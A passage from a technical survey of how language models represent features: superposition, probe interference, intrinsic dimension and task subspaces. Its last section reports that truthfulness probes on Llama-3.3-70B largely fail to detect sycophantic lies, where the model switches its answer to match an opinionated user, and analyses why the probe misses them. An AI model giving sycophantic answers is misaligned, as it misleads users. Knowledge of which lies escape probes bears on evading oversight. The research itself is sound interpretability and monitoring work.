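The sum on the right is interference. For random directions, each overlap φⱼ·φᵢ averages zero and has variance 1/D. If all strengths are 1, the variances of the roughly s overlaps add up to about s/D, so the interference has standard deviation of about √(s/D).

A probe that classifies a feature as present when the projection exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when the interference exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction. The table shows how often this happens in 4,096 dimensions, assuming normally distributed interference.

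| Active features (s) | Standard deviation of interference | Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | Expected false alarms per text among 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 10.1 | Practically none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 2.3 | About 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 1.0 | About 15,000 |

With 50 active features, the readout is nearly perfect. With 1,000, it produces about fifteen false alarms for every feature that is present, and misses 16% of the features that are present. The total number of features doesn't affect the size of the interference, only the number of chances for a false alarm.

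Explained variance can be a misleading measure of the same readout. With s = 50 and F = 100,000, each feature is active in one text in 2,000, so its variance is about 0.0005, while the variance of the interference is 0.012. A linear regression can then explain only about 4% of the feature's variance, although the threshold detects the feature almost without error. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns for this reason that a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. A concept active in half the texts, as favourable sentiment might be, has a variance of 0.25, and a regression would explain about 95% of it despite the same interference.

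### On-or-off features, correlations and trained probes

If features are only on or off, a given set of active features produces a single point, so the local dimension is zero. An estimator would still return a positive number, because it would compare texts with different active features. The readout works as before, since the table already assumes every active feature has strength 1.

Correlations between features matter more, because the calculation relies on positive and negative overlaps largely cancelling. If fifty features that often occur together each had the typical overlap of 0.016 with the sentiment direction, all positive, their interference would add up to 0.78, enough to make a neutral text look favourable.

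Overlap between directions can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes autoencoders (networks that compress their input and then rebuild it) trained on lists of which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so the presence of one word helped to reconstruct the others. The directions formed clusters of related words and circles like those Engels and colleagues found for days and months. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, from a small set of features with human ratings, that language models also use overlapping directions to encode how features are related. An overlap between "dog" and "puppy" is therefore poor evidence that the model has too few dimensions to represent them without overlap.

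A trained probe can cancel some of the interference, as the logistic regression probe for sentiment cancelled formality in the earlier example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the features' directions can overlap a great deal, as long as each feature's probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

A probe that cancels other features loses the part of its own direction that it shares with them, so each feature it doesn't cancel interferes more. If the probe is perpendicular to M random directions, the remaining interference has a standard deviation of about √(r/(D − M)), where r is the number of active features that it doesn't cancel. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 active features come from a set of 2,000 common ones. If a probe cancels all 2,000, only 50 active features still interfere, and the standard deviation of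 their interference is √(50/(4,096 − 2,000)), or 0.15. The threshold is then 3.2 standard deviations away, compared with 1.0 for the simple readout. So a successful sentiment probe doesn't imply that few features are active.

When there are more features (F) than dimensions (D), linear probes cannot recover every feature exactly. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total error for independent features with equal variance. If each feature has one unit of variance, linear probes must leave at least F − D units unexplained in total. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 96% of the variance, which agrees with the regression example above.

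### The toy model behind the hypothesis

The possibility of storing extra features doesn't mean that training will produce this arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can in a very small network. Its input is a list x of F feature values, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to D numbers and tries to rebuild it:

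h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

A network with two dimensions for five features kept more of them when they were zero more often. When the features were never zero, it kept only the two most important, along perpendicular directions. When they were zero 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU always kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

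Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two yes-or-no features stored in one number. Let h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A positive h means f₁ is present and a negative h means f₂ is present, so the reconstruction fails only when both are present and cancel. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only f₁ and always guessing 0 for f₂ gives an expected error of p, so storing both features gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. A purely linear readout can explain at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are, because it can't turn the −1 that f₂ produces into a 0 for f₁.

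Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how large this benefit can be in a similar network in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and used features that could be positive or negative. With perpendicular directions, the network can reduce its error by an amount proportional to pD. With overlapping directions and a cube, the reduction is proportional to pD³ when the features are rare enough and there are more than D³ of them. For D = 10, the reduction rises from 10p to 1,000p, ignoring constant factors. Their numerical tests with 6,000 features agreed with the proof for very rare features.

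Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks. Their toy networks tend to give important features their own dimensions and make less important ones share. If this carries over, a language model might reserve a dimension for sentiment, since sentiment affects many predictions about a review. We would then expect a clean sentiment direction even in a layer where thousands of rarer features are in superposition, because sentiment itself would not be.

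### How many features fit

The interference table describes typical texts. Garg and colleagues studied a stricter requirement, with one fixed linear probe per feature and an error below ε for every possible combination of at most s active features, with strengths between −1 and 1. If the directions all overlap by less than ε/s, the total interference always stays below ε. Their proof shows that random directions can achieve this when D is about

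4s² ln F / ε²

For fixed s and ε, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the basic claim of superposition. But the guarantee requires many dimensions when many features are active. With ε = 0.5, F = 100,000 and s = 50, the formula requires about 460,000 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee covers only four active features at a time. The simple readout can handle about fifty because typical texts don't activate fifty features whose overlaps all point the same way.

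Garg and colleagues also proved that a better choice of directions and probes can't help much. The overlaps between probes and directions form a square table, where the entry in row i and column j is the overlap between the probe for feature i and the direction of feature j. The table's rank is at most D, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem by Alon implies that if the rank of such a table is low, some entries off the diagonal must be large. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large enough group of features and count the pairs with large overlaps. They show that if D is too small, some probe has overlaps greater than ε/s in magnitude with at least 2s other features. At least s of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those s features together shifts the probe's reading by more than ε.

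The number of dimensions needed to read features linearly must therefore grow at least as fast as (s²/log s)·log(F/s), or roughly with the square of the number of active features, s. A nonlinear decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation needs only on the order of s·log(F/s) dimensions, which is roughly proportional to s. The lower bound for linear reading also holds for yes-or-no features read with a threshold.

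These results limit what can be guaranteed for every combination of features, but not every combination occurs in real texts. The results therefore don't rule out linear probes that work well on average in a layer with tens or even hundreds of active features.

### Comparing the model with measured dimensions

An estimator would recover s, the number of active features, only if a text's nearest neighbours had the same active features. With 100,000 features and 50 active in each text, there are about 10¹⁸⁵ possible sets, and two random texts have only a 2.5% chance of sharing a feature. In a sample of 10,000 independent texts, the neighbours would nearly always lie on different flat pieces, so an estimated intrinsic dimension in the tens would not imply that tens of features are active.

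We can roughly calculate the dimension TwoNN would estimate. If features are either on or off, the squared distance between two texts that share no active features is about 2s. With s = 50, nearly all pairs of texts are about 10 apart, with a spread of about 0.1. A text's first and second nearest neighbours then differ in distance by only about 0.3%, so TwoNN would estimate a dimension of over 300. If feature strengths instead vary uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, the distances spread out more, but the estimate would still be roughly 150. Both estimates are well above the measured peaks, which are at most a few tens.

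The mismatch is even clearer in the variance. If the features are independent, equally common and equally strong, and their directions are random, the participation ratio of the activations is about FD/(F + D), or about 3,900 in the example. Lee and colleagues found participation ratios below their estimates of intrinsic dimension, which were on the order of ten.

The simplest version of the sparse-sum model is therefore wrong for the middle layers. The features must differ greatly in strength or frequency, or occur together often enough to confine most of the variation to a few tens of directions. One version that would fit has a few dozen strong, common features and a very large number of weak or rare ones. The strong features would largely determine the distances between texts, and so the estimated intrinsic dimension, while the weak or rare ones would account for the many additional linear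 dimensions that each carry little of the variation. But a language model can represent a few dozen strong features without superposition, because its layers have thousands of dimensions, enough to give each of these features its own perpendicular direction.

Superposition fits how the two dimensions change with model width. If a model has more features than dimensions, widening it lets the features spread into the added dimensions, so the linear dimension should grow with width. The intrinsic dimension should change little, because the number of features active in one text depends mostly on the text. Lee's team found this pattern in the Pythia models. It is only weak evidence for superposition, since a wider model could also learn more features without ever having more features than dimensions, or fill the extra dimensions with small variations that represent nothing.

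The sparse-sum model also doesn't explain why the dimension peaks in the middle layers. We can assume that more features are active there, or that their strengths are more even, but neither assumption follows from superposition.

### Attempts to measure superposition in real networks

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tried to count the features in a layer without knowing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, and calculated each direction's share of the total activity. Their count of effective features is e^H, where H is the entropy of these shares. Schulte and Rügamer applied the same formula to shares of the variance.

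A thousand directions with equal shares count as 1,000 effective features, and directions that are rarely active add little to the count. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

In toy networks whose features were known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the network's weights. It stayed at or below about 1 in small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences. When the team compressed these models to fewer dimensions than they had effective features (12 for reversing and 10 for sorting), the models lost accuracy and did not pack the features more tightly. The team attributes this to the tasks using most of their features on every input, so that the features aren't sparse enough to share dimensions.

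Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoders from earlier work. The number of effective features was highest in an early MLP, at about 20 per neuron. The paper gives the count for this MLP as 10,000 in one place and 5,600 in another. Across the layers, the count rose early, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell at the end. They compare this pattern with published hunchback profiles of intrinsic dimension, but did not estimate the intrinsic dimension of the same activations. Pythia-70M is also far smaller than the models in which Cheng's team found the peak, so the resemblance is weak evidence about those models.

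A more basic problem is that the count depends on the autoencoder. In a test on a small network, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, provided the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept growing, because the autoencoder split single features into several. The team recommends comparing counts only between networks measured in the same way. The count also doesn't measure interference. A sparse autoencoder with a large dictionary could probably use more directions than dimensions to represent even a plain Gaussian cloud, which has no sparse features to find.

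Features can be counted more reliably in the output layer, where they are known. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 coordinates has a direction for each token, so most of these directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Liu's group that treated tokens as features and predicted that the loss would fall in proportion to 1/D as the overlaps shrink, where D is the number of coordinates. In open language models, the loss fell in proportion to D to the power −0.91 (±0.04), close to the predicted −1. This supports superposition in the output layer, but Liu's group did not measure the middle layers, and other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

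Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established. Several familiar observations are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they could also occur without it. Many neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but they would also do so if the concept directions were perpendicular and didn't line up with individual neurons. Successfully probing for a concept or steering a model along a direction shows that individual concepts have directions, which would be just as true if there were fewer concepts than dimensions.

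### What would show superposition in a middle layer

If superposition is the explanation, a middle layer should hold more features than it has dimensions, and these features should interfere measurably. Researchers could test both predictions.

Establishing the first claim requires more than 4,096 distinct concepts, not just that many working probes. In the forty-dimensional Gaussian cloud, a probe can read the projection onto any direction, so any number of different probes would work, even though they would all read mixtures of the same forty coordinates. One way to check that the concepts are distinct is to label many texts for every concept and compute the principal components of the table of labels. If describing the table takes clearly more than D components, and a linear probe with a threshold still detects each concept accurately on new texts, the layer holds more than D distinct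 features. This test would be more practical on a narrow model, because one with 512 coordinates would require only somewhat more than 512 distinct concepts.

Running the same test on an untrained copy of the model would provide a baseline. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni's group that a suitable random one-layer network makes every "A and B" combination of its yes-or-no inputs linearly readable. Some concepts in a trained model might be readable for the same reason, without the model having learned to represent them.

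Unnamed features are harder to count because different dictionaries can fit the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes a principled way to choose between them. Suppose that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K dictionary directions, each with a non-negative strength, and that the texts cover the possible combinations well enough. Then any other dictionary that offers an efficient trade-off between its size and the number of features per text must sometimes use at least 2K features. Real activations may meet these conditions only roughly, but if they come close, the number of features has a definite value. Finding the dictionary is a separate problem.

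To test for interference, a researcher could use separate sets of texts to estimate the direction φ_A of one concept and the probe weights w_B of an unrelated one. Adding concept A to a text should then change the probe's reading of concept B by α_A(w_B·φ_A), even though B hasn't changed. Across many pairs of concepts, these predicted errors should match the measured ones. The concepts must be unrelated because the directions of related concepts may overlap as a result of that relationship. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" interfere with one another, as do "heads" and "tails", but there is no interference between the two groups.

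When each probe uses its concept's own direction, the errors from interference should grow roughly with the square root of the number of active features, so texts that involve more concepts should give noisier readings. The errors should also shrink as models get wider. If the number and strength of the active features stay the same, the standard deviation should fall by a factor of about 1.4 between the Pythia models with 2,560 and 5,120 coordinates. If the errors were unrelated to both the overlaps and the width, it would be hard to maintain that superposition limits what probes can read in these layers.

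## Testing a union of task subspaces as the explanation

Each kind of text, such as French contracts or Python functions, might use its own small set of directions in a language model's middle layers. A layer that looks high-dimensional on mixed text would then be a collection of low-dimensional subspaces, one for each task or topic. This could explain the large linear dimension, which the simplest version of superposition also produces, but it raises the estimated intrinsic dimension only under certain conditions.

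### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose that a layer with 4,096 coordinates handles 200 tasks, and that a text from task t has the activation

h = c_t + W_t z

Here c_t is the centre of the task's activations, W_t is a matrix of ten perpendicular unit vectors, and z is a list of ten numbers that vary from text to text. Each task's ten directions are perpendicular to those of every other task, and each centre lies in its own task's subspace, so the activations from all 200 tasks together span 200 × 10 = 2,000 dimensions. A small enough neighbourhood of a typical point contains activations from only that point's task, so the dimension there is 10. The whole union also has intrinsic dimension 10, because a union has the same dimension as its highest-dimensional piece.

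The tasks need separate centres to form distinct clouds. If every cloud were a Gaussian centred at the origin with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the average squared distance between two texts would be 20, whether or not they came from the same task. Moving each centre 10 units from the origin raises the average between tasks to 220 and leaves the average within a task at 20.

Now a researcher samples 10,000 texts, 50 from each task, and runs GRIDE. As in the experiments by Osman and colleagues, k is the farther of the two neighbours it compares. With 50 texts per task, the switch from local to global dimension begins at k = 50 and is complete at k = 100. A rough calculation for the Gaussian clouds gives these estimates:

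| Scale (k) | Neighbours compared | Where the neighbours come from | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8th and 16th | Both from the point's own task | About 6 |
| 64 | 32nd and 64th | The nearer from its own task, the farther from another | Below 1 |
| 128 | 64th and 128th | Both from other tasks | About 30 |

The estimate at k = 16 is below the true value of 10 because 50 points are too few to sample a ten-dimensional cloud densely. At k = 64, the estimate falls below 1 because the farther neighbour lies across an empty gap, nearly three times as far away as the nearer one. On a line, it would be only twice as far away. At k = 128, the estimate reflects the arrangement of the whole collection, so it depends on how far apart the tasks are. It would be about 50 if the centres were 20 units from the origin.

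No scale gives an estimate near 2,000. A union of task subspaces therefore explains a high linear dimension, but it raises the estimated intrinsic dimension only when neighbourhoods contain points from more than one task.

Neighbourhoods probably cross in general text. For 10,000 texts and k = 64, the switch to the global regime is complete at 313 groups of equal size, and a web corpus could easily contain more topics than that. The union would also help explain why the linear and intrinsic dimensions are so far apart. Each new task with its own directions adds to the linear dimension, but the estimated intrinsic dimension levels off. In Osman's experiment at k = 512, datasets with 2,500 and 5,000 different nouns had almost the same estimates.

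Two observations count against the simple picture of widely separated clouds. First, Osman's estimates rose through the switch, without the dip that the example produces at k = 64. The clouds for different nouns must therefore lie close together, and the same may be true of tasks. Second, the texts, and hence the number of tasks, are the same in every layer, so a union can produce a peak in the middle layers only if the arrangement of the tasks, or the variation within them, changes from layer to layer.

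### Sparse sums are unions too

The sparse sums of the previous section already form a union of subspaces, with one subspace for each set of active features. The 200-task example is a special case with F = 2,000 features, divided into 200 fixed blocks of ten, where only one block is active at a time (s = 10). If any ten features could be active together, there would be about 3 × 10²⁶ subspaces instead of 200.

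*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) illustrates the idea with five features in three dimensions. Three have directions in a horizontal plane, and the other two lie along the vertical axis. If every activation combines one horizontal feature with one vertical feature, the activations lie on six flat, two-dimensional pieces. Each horizontal direction belongs to two of these pieces, and each vertical direction belongs to three.

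We can also write a union as a sparse sum. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models a layer as up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions. It then combines all the centres and directions into one dictionary, which has 352,000 entries for 32,000 regions. An activation that clearly belongs to one region uses only eleven entries.

The two explanations therefore differ in whether the pieces share directions. If each task has its own directions, each direction is useful in only one task, whereas in an ordinary sparse sum the same direction recurs in many combinations. Favourable sentiment, for example, could be active together with "film", "restaurant" or "contract". The number of separate subspaces is also limited. A layer with 4,096 coordinates can hold at most 409 perpendicular subspaces of ten dimensions, so the subspace for any further task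 could not be perpendicular to all the others.

### Why one successful probe does not settle the matter

A probe that reads sentiment in every task might seem to prove that the tasks share a sentiment direction. But suppose that each task has its own direction for sentiment, u₁, …, u₂₀₀, all perpendicular to one another, and that each task's centre has no component along its sentiment direction. A probe could then use the weights

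w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₀₀

For a text from task t, every term of w except u_t is perpendicular to the activation, so w·h = u_t·h. The probe therefore classifies sentiment without error in all 200 tasks, even though they share no common direction. Testing it on new texts from the same tasks would not reveal this. On a 201st task whose sentiment direction is perpendicular to the other 200, the probe would always output zero.

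If the tasks shared one sentiment direction, a probe trained on a few of them would also work on the rest. For example, the subspace for each of the 200 tasks could combine this shared direction with nine of its own. The layer would then have a linear dimension of 1 + 200 × 9 = 1,801, while the dimension at each point would still be 10. So a union of task subspaces is compatible with a general concept direction only if the subspaces share at least that direction. We can check whether they do by testing a probe on tasks left out of its training, as in the earlier test with film and restaurant reviews.

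### Subspaces found during in-context learning

The clearest evidence for low-dimensional task subspaces comes from in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 34 relations, such as countries and their capitals, with twelve examples of a relation in each prompt. A subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, held 98% of the variation that the last token's activation shared with the target answers.

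The team then tested whether the model uses this subspace. They corrupted the prompts, for instance by shuffling the answers in the examples, which lowered accuracy from 66% to 40%. Replacing the whole activation with the one from the intact prompt raised accuracy to 65.5%. Replacing only the part inside the 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Replacing everything outside the subspace had no effect.

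These results support a compact subspace for the relations as a group, but not a separate subspace for each. If all 34 relations had separate directions, 73 dimensions would leave only about two for each. The method also discards variation unrelated to the answers, so 73 is not the dimension of the full set of activations. Other experiments suggest that more distant tasks use different directions. Inserting the activation for a new relation using the learned subspace changed the answer to fit that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a subspace of the same size from an unrelated task and 2.3% for a random one.

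The part of the activation outside the subspace also carries useful information about the task, so the subspace is less self-contained than the results with spoiled prompts suggest. In another experiment, Tang's team started from a prompt without examples and added only the changes that examples would have caused outside the subspace. Accuracy was 39% when the changes came from one example and 58% when they came from twelve.

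The team found this subspace at layer 30 of 32, which is the main difficulty in using it to explain the middle layers. Replacing the whole activation had almost no effect up to layer 14, a visible effect from about layer 15 and a strong one after layer 21. When the team fitted a new subspace at every layer, swapping the full activation began to work in the middle layers, at an earlier layer than swapping the subspace did. They infer that the model has information about the task in the middle layers before it compresses that information into a few directions. A union of compact task subspaces in the middle layers would require nearly the reverse.

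In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an earlier transition, around layers 36 to 40 of 80 in Llama-3.1 70B. The model had to name objects from descriptions, such as the moon from "Earth's natural satellite". Using 1,854 concepts, the team counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance, and this number rose sharply in the middle layers. From there on, the layers shared much the same dominant directions, and the concepts' arrangement stayed similar when the team changed the examples in the prompt.

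Linear dimension rose even though all these prompts set the same task, so a union of task subspaces isn't necessary to produce such a rise. One could still divide the 1,854 objects into smaller groups, such as animals and tools, and treat each as a separate piece of the union. But if every group of related texts counts as a task, the explanation becomes very hard to refute.

### Topics, regions and partitions

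Topics provide a broader test than relations. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, collected 14,560 to 20,000 abstracts from each of six scientific fields and ran them through eleven models. Within a field, the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance was often less than 10% of the number of coordinates. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that could still be about 400 components.

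The fields also formed distinct clusters. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a hyperplane separated each of the fifteen pairs of fields without error. Each pair had more than 31,000 abstracts, far above the halfway point of 8,194 that Cover's formula gives for 4,096 dimensions, so this separation wasn't automatic. But it doesn't show that each field has its own subspace, because two clusters can have different centres and still vary along exactly the same directions. The small number of components doesn't show it either, since the same few hundred directions could dominate in all six fields.

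The results also don't single out the middle layers. Separability was strongest towards the end of the network. The layers with the fewest components were at the beginning and end in GPT and Gemma models, but in the middle in Llama models.

Shafran's team fitted their regions at about one-third and two-thirds of the depth, closer to the peak. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 million activations from general text, taken at layers 8 and 22. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a theme such as films. In a sample of regions, the directions usually had recognisable meanings, such as different film genres. With 32,000 regions, most of those in Llama still covered broad themes, while those in Gemma-2-2B had become mostly narrow.

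This is good evidence that a union of flat pieces is a useful description of these layers. It is weak evidence of the pieces' true dimension, because the team fixed that at ten in advance to keep training manageable. Flat pieces can also approximate a single curved surface, just as small tiles can cover a dome. The team found that neighbouring pieces often had related meanings and that concepts such as emotions spread over several of them. We would expect this if the pieces were parts of a larger curved surface, whereas separate tasks would give isolated pieces.

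Huang and Hahn tried to find subspaces without using task or topic labels. Their method rotates the activation space and divides it into perpendicular subspaces so that points within each subspace are as close as possible to their nearest neighbours. It merges two subspaces if knowing an activation's position in one still reveals a lot about its position in the other. They tested the method on a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups, with at most one feature per group active at a time, and the method recovered the two groups' subspaces from the activations alone.

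They then applied the method to GPT-2 Small and replaced one subspace at a time, in places where earlier research had established what information the model uses. They measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for complete concentration. Their subspaces scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random division.

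Such a partition differs from a union of task subspaces. Every activation has a part in each of Huang and Hahn's subspaces, whereas each activation in the 200-task example belongs to just one subspace. If activations instead had an independent ten-dimensional part in all 200, their intrinsic dimension would be 2,000. The partition results therefore favour directions that many kinds of text share, and support the idea that a model keeps a given type of information, such as the previous token, in the same subspace whatever its value.

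### Dimension within tasks and across subjects

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies to track both intrinsic dimension and topic clusters across layers. The study used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects, with at least 100 per subject. Some prompts contained only the question, and others began with up to five solved examples.

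In Llama-3-8B, the estimated dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention module to a peak near layer 16. The peak was 14 without examples and 16.5 with five. Questions clustered most cleanly by subject much earlier, at layers 3 and 4. With five examples, in each of 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect match), the match between clusters and subjects reached 0.82 with five examples and stayed below 0.27 with none.

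The union explanation could account for the delay between the clusters and the peak. GRIDE compared the 16th and 32nd neighbours here, so at layer 4 both would mostly come from the question's own subject, and the estimate would mainly reflect that subject. As the clusters loosened, more neighbours would come from other subjects and raise the estimate. However, the peak was lower without examples, when the subjects were less distinct throughout the network. If mixing between subjects were the main cause of the peak, we would expect it to be higher. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the match between whole clusters and subjects doesn't give the exact share of a question's nearest neighbours that come from its own subject.

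Estimates for separate tasks also cast doubt on pooling as the main cause. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports intrinsic dimensions for individual datasets, including film reviews and groups of school subjects, mostly between 5 and 38. The upper end is close to the peaks of about 40 for general text. If general text had a high dimension mainly because it mixes tasks, a single dataset should usually give a much lower estimate. The comparison is rough because the models, sample sizes and texts differ, and one set of film reviews can contain many topics. In image networks, Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rose even within single categories, so a rise doesn't require a mixture of categories.

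### Estimating dimension per task and for the pooled tasks

To test the union directly, a researcher could estimate the intrinsic dimension of each task separately and of all the tasks pooled, using the same number of texts each time. For example, they could collect 1,000 texts for each of 200 tasks, all matched in length and ending in the same token, then build the pooled sample from five texts per task. Because every sample would contain 1,000 texts, a difference between the estimates couldn't come from one sample having fewer texts. At k = 16, the per-task estimate would be local and the pooled one global.

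In the Gaussian example, the estimates would be about 9 for a single task and 40 for the pooled sample. The pooled estimate could be higher because the tasks have different centres, different directions or both. To separate these causes, a researcher can subtract each task's average activation and estimate the pooled dimension again. The new estimate would be about 30 if each task had its own ten directions, and about 9 if they all used the same ten.

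As a second check, the researcher computes the principal angles between every pair of task subspaces, each spanned by the leading principal components of its task. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those already used. The average squared cosine of these angles is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Xu's team used this measure to compare layers.

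Unrelated subspaces can overlap by chance, so the measure needs a baseline. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two random subspaces of p and q dimensions have an expected overlap of max(p, q)/D, where D is the number of coordinates. For two ten-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0024. A single shared direction would raise their overlap to at least 0.1, which is easy to detect. Large subspaces overlap much more by chance. The paper reports an overlap of 0.683 between subspaces of several hundred dimensions in GPT-2's activations, but the expected overlap for random subspaces of the same sizes is 0.592.

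The researcher should also assign the texts to tasks at random and repeat the calculation. A few tens of directions hold most of the variance in real activations, so even these random groups will overlap strongly. Their overlap shows what to expect if all tasks vary along the same directions. The overlap between the real tasks should fall between this value and the overlap between random subspaces.

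| Result in the middle layers | Most likely source of the high estimate |
|---|---|
| Low per task, high when pooled, with overlap near the value for random subspaces | Separate task subspaces |
| Low per task, high when pooled, with clear overlap | Different combinations of directions that recur across tasks |
| Nearly as high per task as when pooled | Variation within each task |

Running the test at every layer would show whether the peak in intrinsic dimension comes from pooling tasks. If it does, intrinsic dimension should peak in the middle layers for the pooled data but stay nearly flat across layers for each task. A sentiment probe trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half would show whether the sentiment direction is shared across tasks.

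Nobody appears to have published the complete test. Osman's experiments come closest, because they hold the total number of texts fixed and vary the number of groups. But they group texts by their final word, and 10,000 Wikipedia passages that end in the same noun can still cover many topics, so the middle peak in that dataset doesn't rule out a union of topics. Doimo's questions already have subject labels, so estimating the dimension within each subject would be an easy first step. But with only 100 to 200 questions per subject, the estimates would probably be much too low, and a full test would need larger sets.

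## Using probes in a high-dimensional layer

A sentiment probe can be nearly perfect on film reviews and useless on restaurant reviews from the same layer. Superposition, separate task subspaces and a gap between local and global dimension predict different patterns of success and failure:

| Explanation | New texts from the same task | Texts from other tasks | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature directions that tasks share | Accurate | Accurate, apart from interference | Errors increase with the number of active features |
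| A separate subspace for each task | Accurate | Close to chance | A probe trained on several tasks works on those tasks but not on a new one |
| A gap between local and global dimension | Accurate if they are as narrow as the training texts | Poor if the training texts were narrow | More varied training texts from the same task improve transfer |

All three predict a good score on held-out texts of the same kind, so only other kinds of text can separate them.

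Published results differ on how well probes transfer between datasets. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that its probes transfer well. At layer 16, the probes for 16 datasets have very similar directions within a benchmark and moderately similar ones across benchmarks, as we would expect if the datasets share a direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes generally do not transfer, except between tasks whose probes have similar directions. It calls most pairs of probes "near-orthogonal", but its cut-off is a cosine of 0.5, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05. Many of those pairs could therefore be much more similar than random directions.

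How well a probe transfers to other question sets can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes for correctness on each of three question sets and tested them on the other two. In Llama, the probes beat the majority-label baseline by 18.9 percentage points on their own set and by 15.2 points on the others. In Gemma, they did worse than the baseline on the other sets, on average.

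### A truth probe that misses flattery

One failed transfer shows how to choose between the explanations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. Each probe was trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical). They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each probe scored above 0.95 on held-out statements of its own kind and also did well on the other four kinds.

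The team then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model changed its answer to match the user's. The probes' AUROC was only about 0.55.

AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, so a badly placed threshold can't explain this. The layer does contain the information, since a probe trained on the sycophantic examples scored above 0.95 on held-out ones.

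To check for interference, we can split the score into two parts. Let s be the distance between the probe's average readings for true and false examples, divided by the spread of the readings within each group. If the readings are normally distributed,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to an s of about 0.18. Suppose that on ordinary statements the distance is 4 and the spread is 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If interference alone caused the failure, the distance would still be 4 and the spread would have to grow to more than 22. If the direction doesn't carry this kind of lie, the spread could stay near 1 while the distance shrinks to 0.18. A twenty-fold increase in spread would be extreme, so the second cause is more likely here. A researcher can check by computing both numbers, without training anything.

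The probes may have missed sycophantic lies because their training data was too narrow. This explanation is less obvious because the probes transferred between subjects as different as geometry and ethics, but none of their training examples included a user with an opinion. One could test it by training a new probe on ordinary true and false statements placed in conversations with opinionated users. If that probe detected sycophantic lies, narrow training data would be the better explanation.

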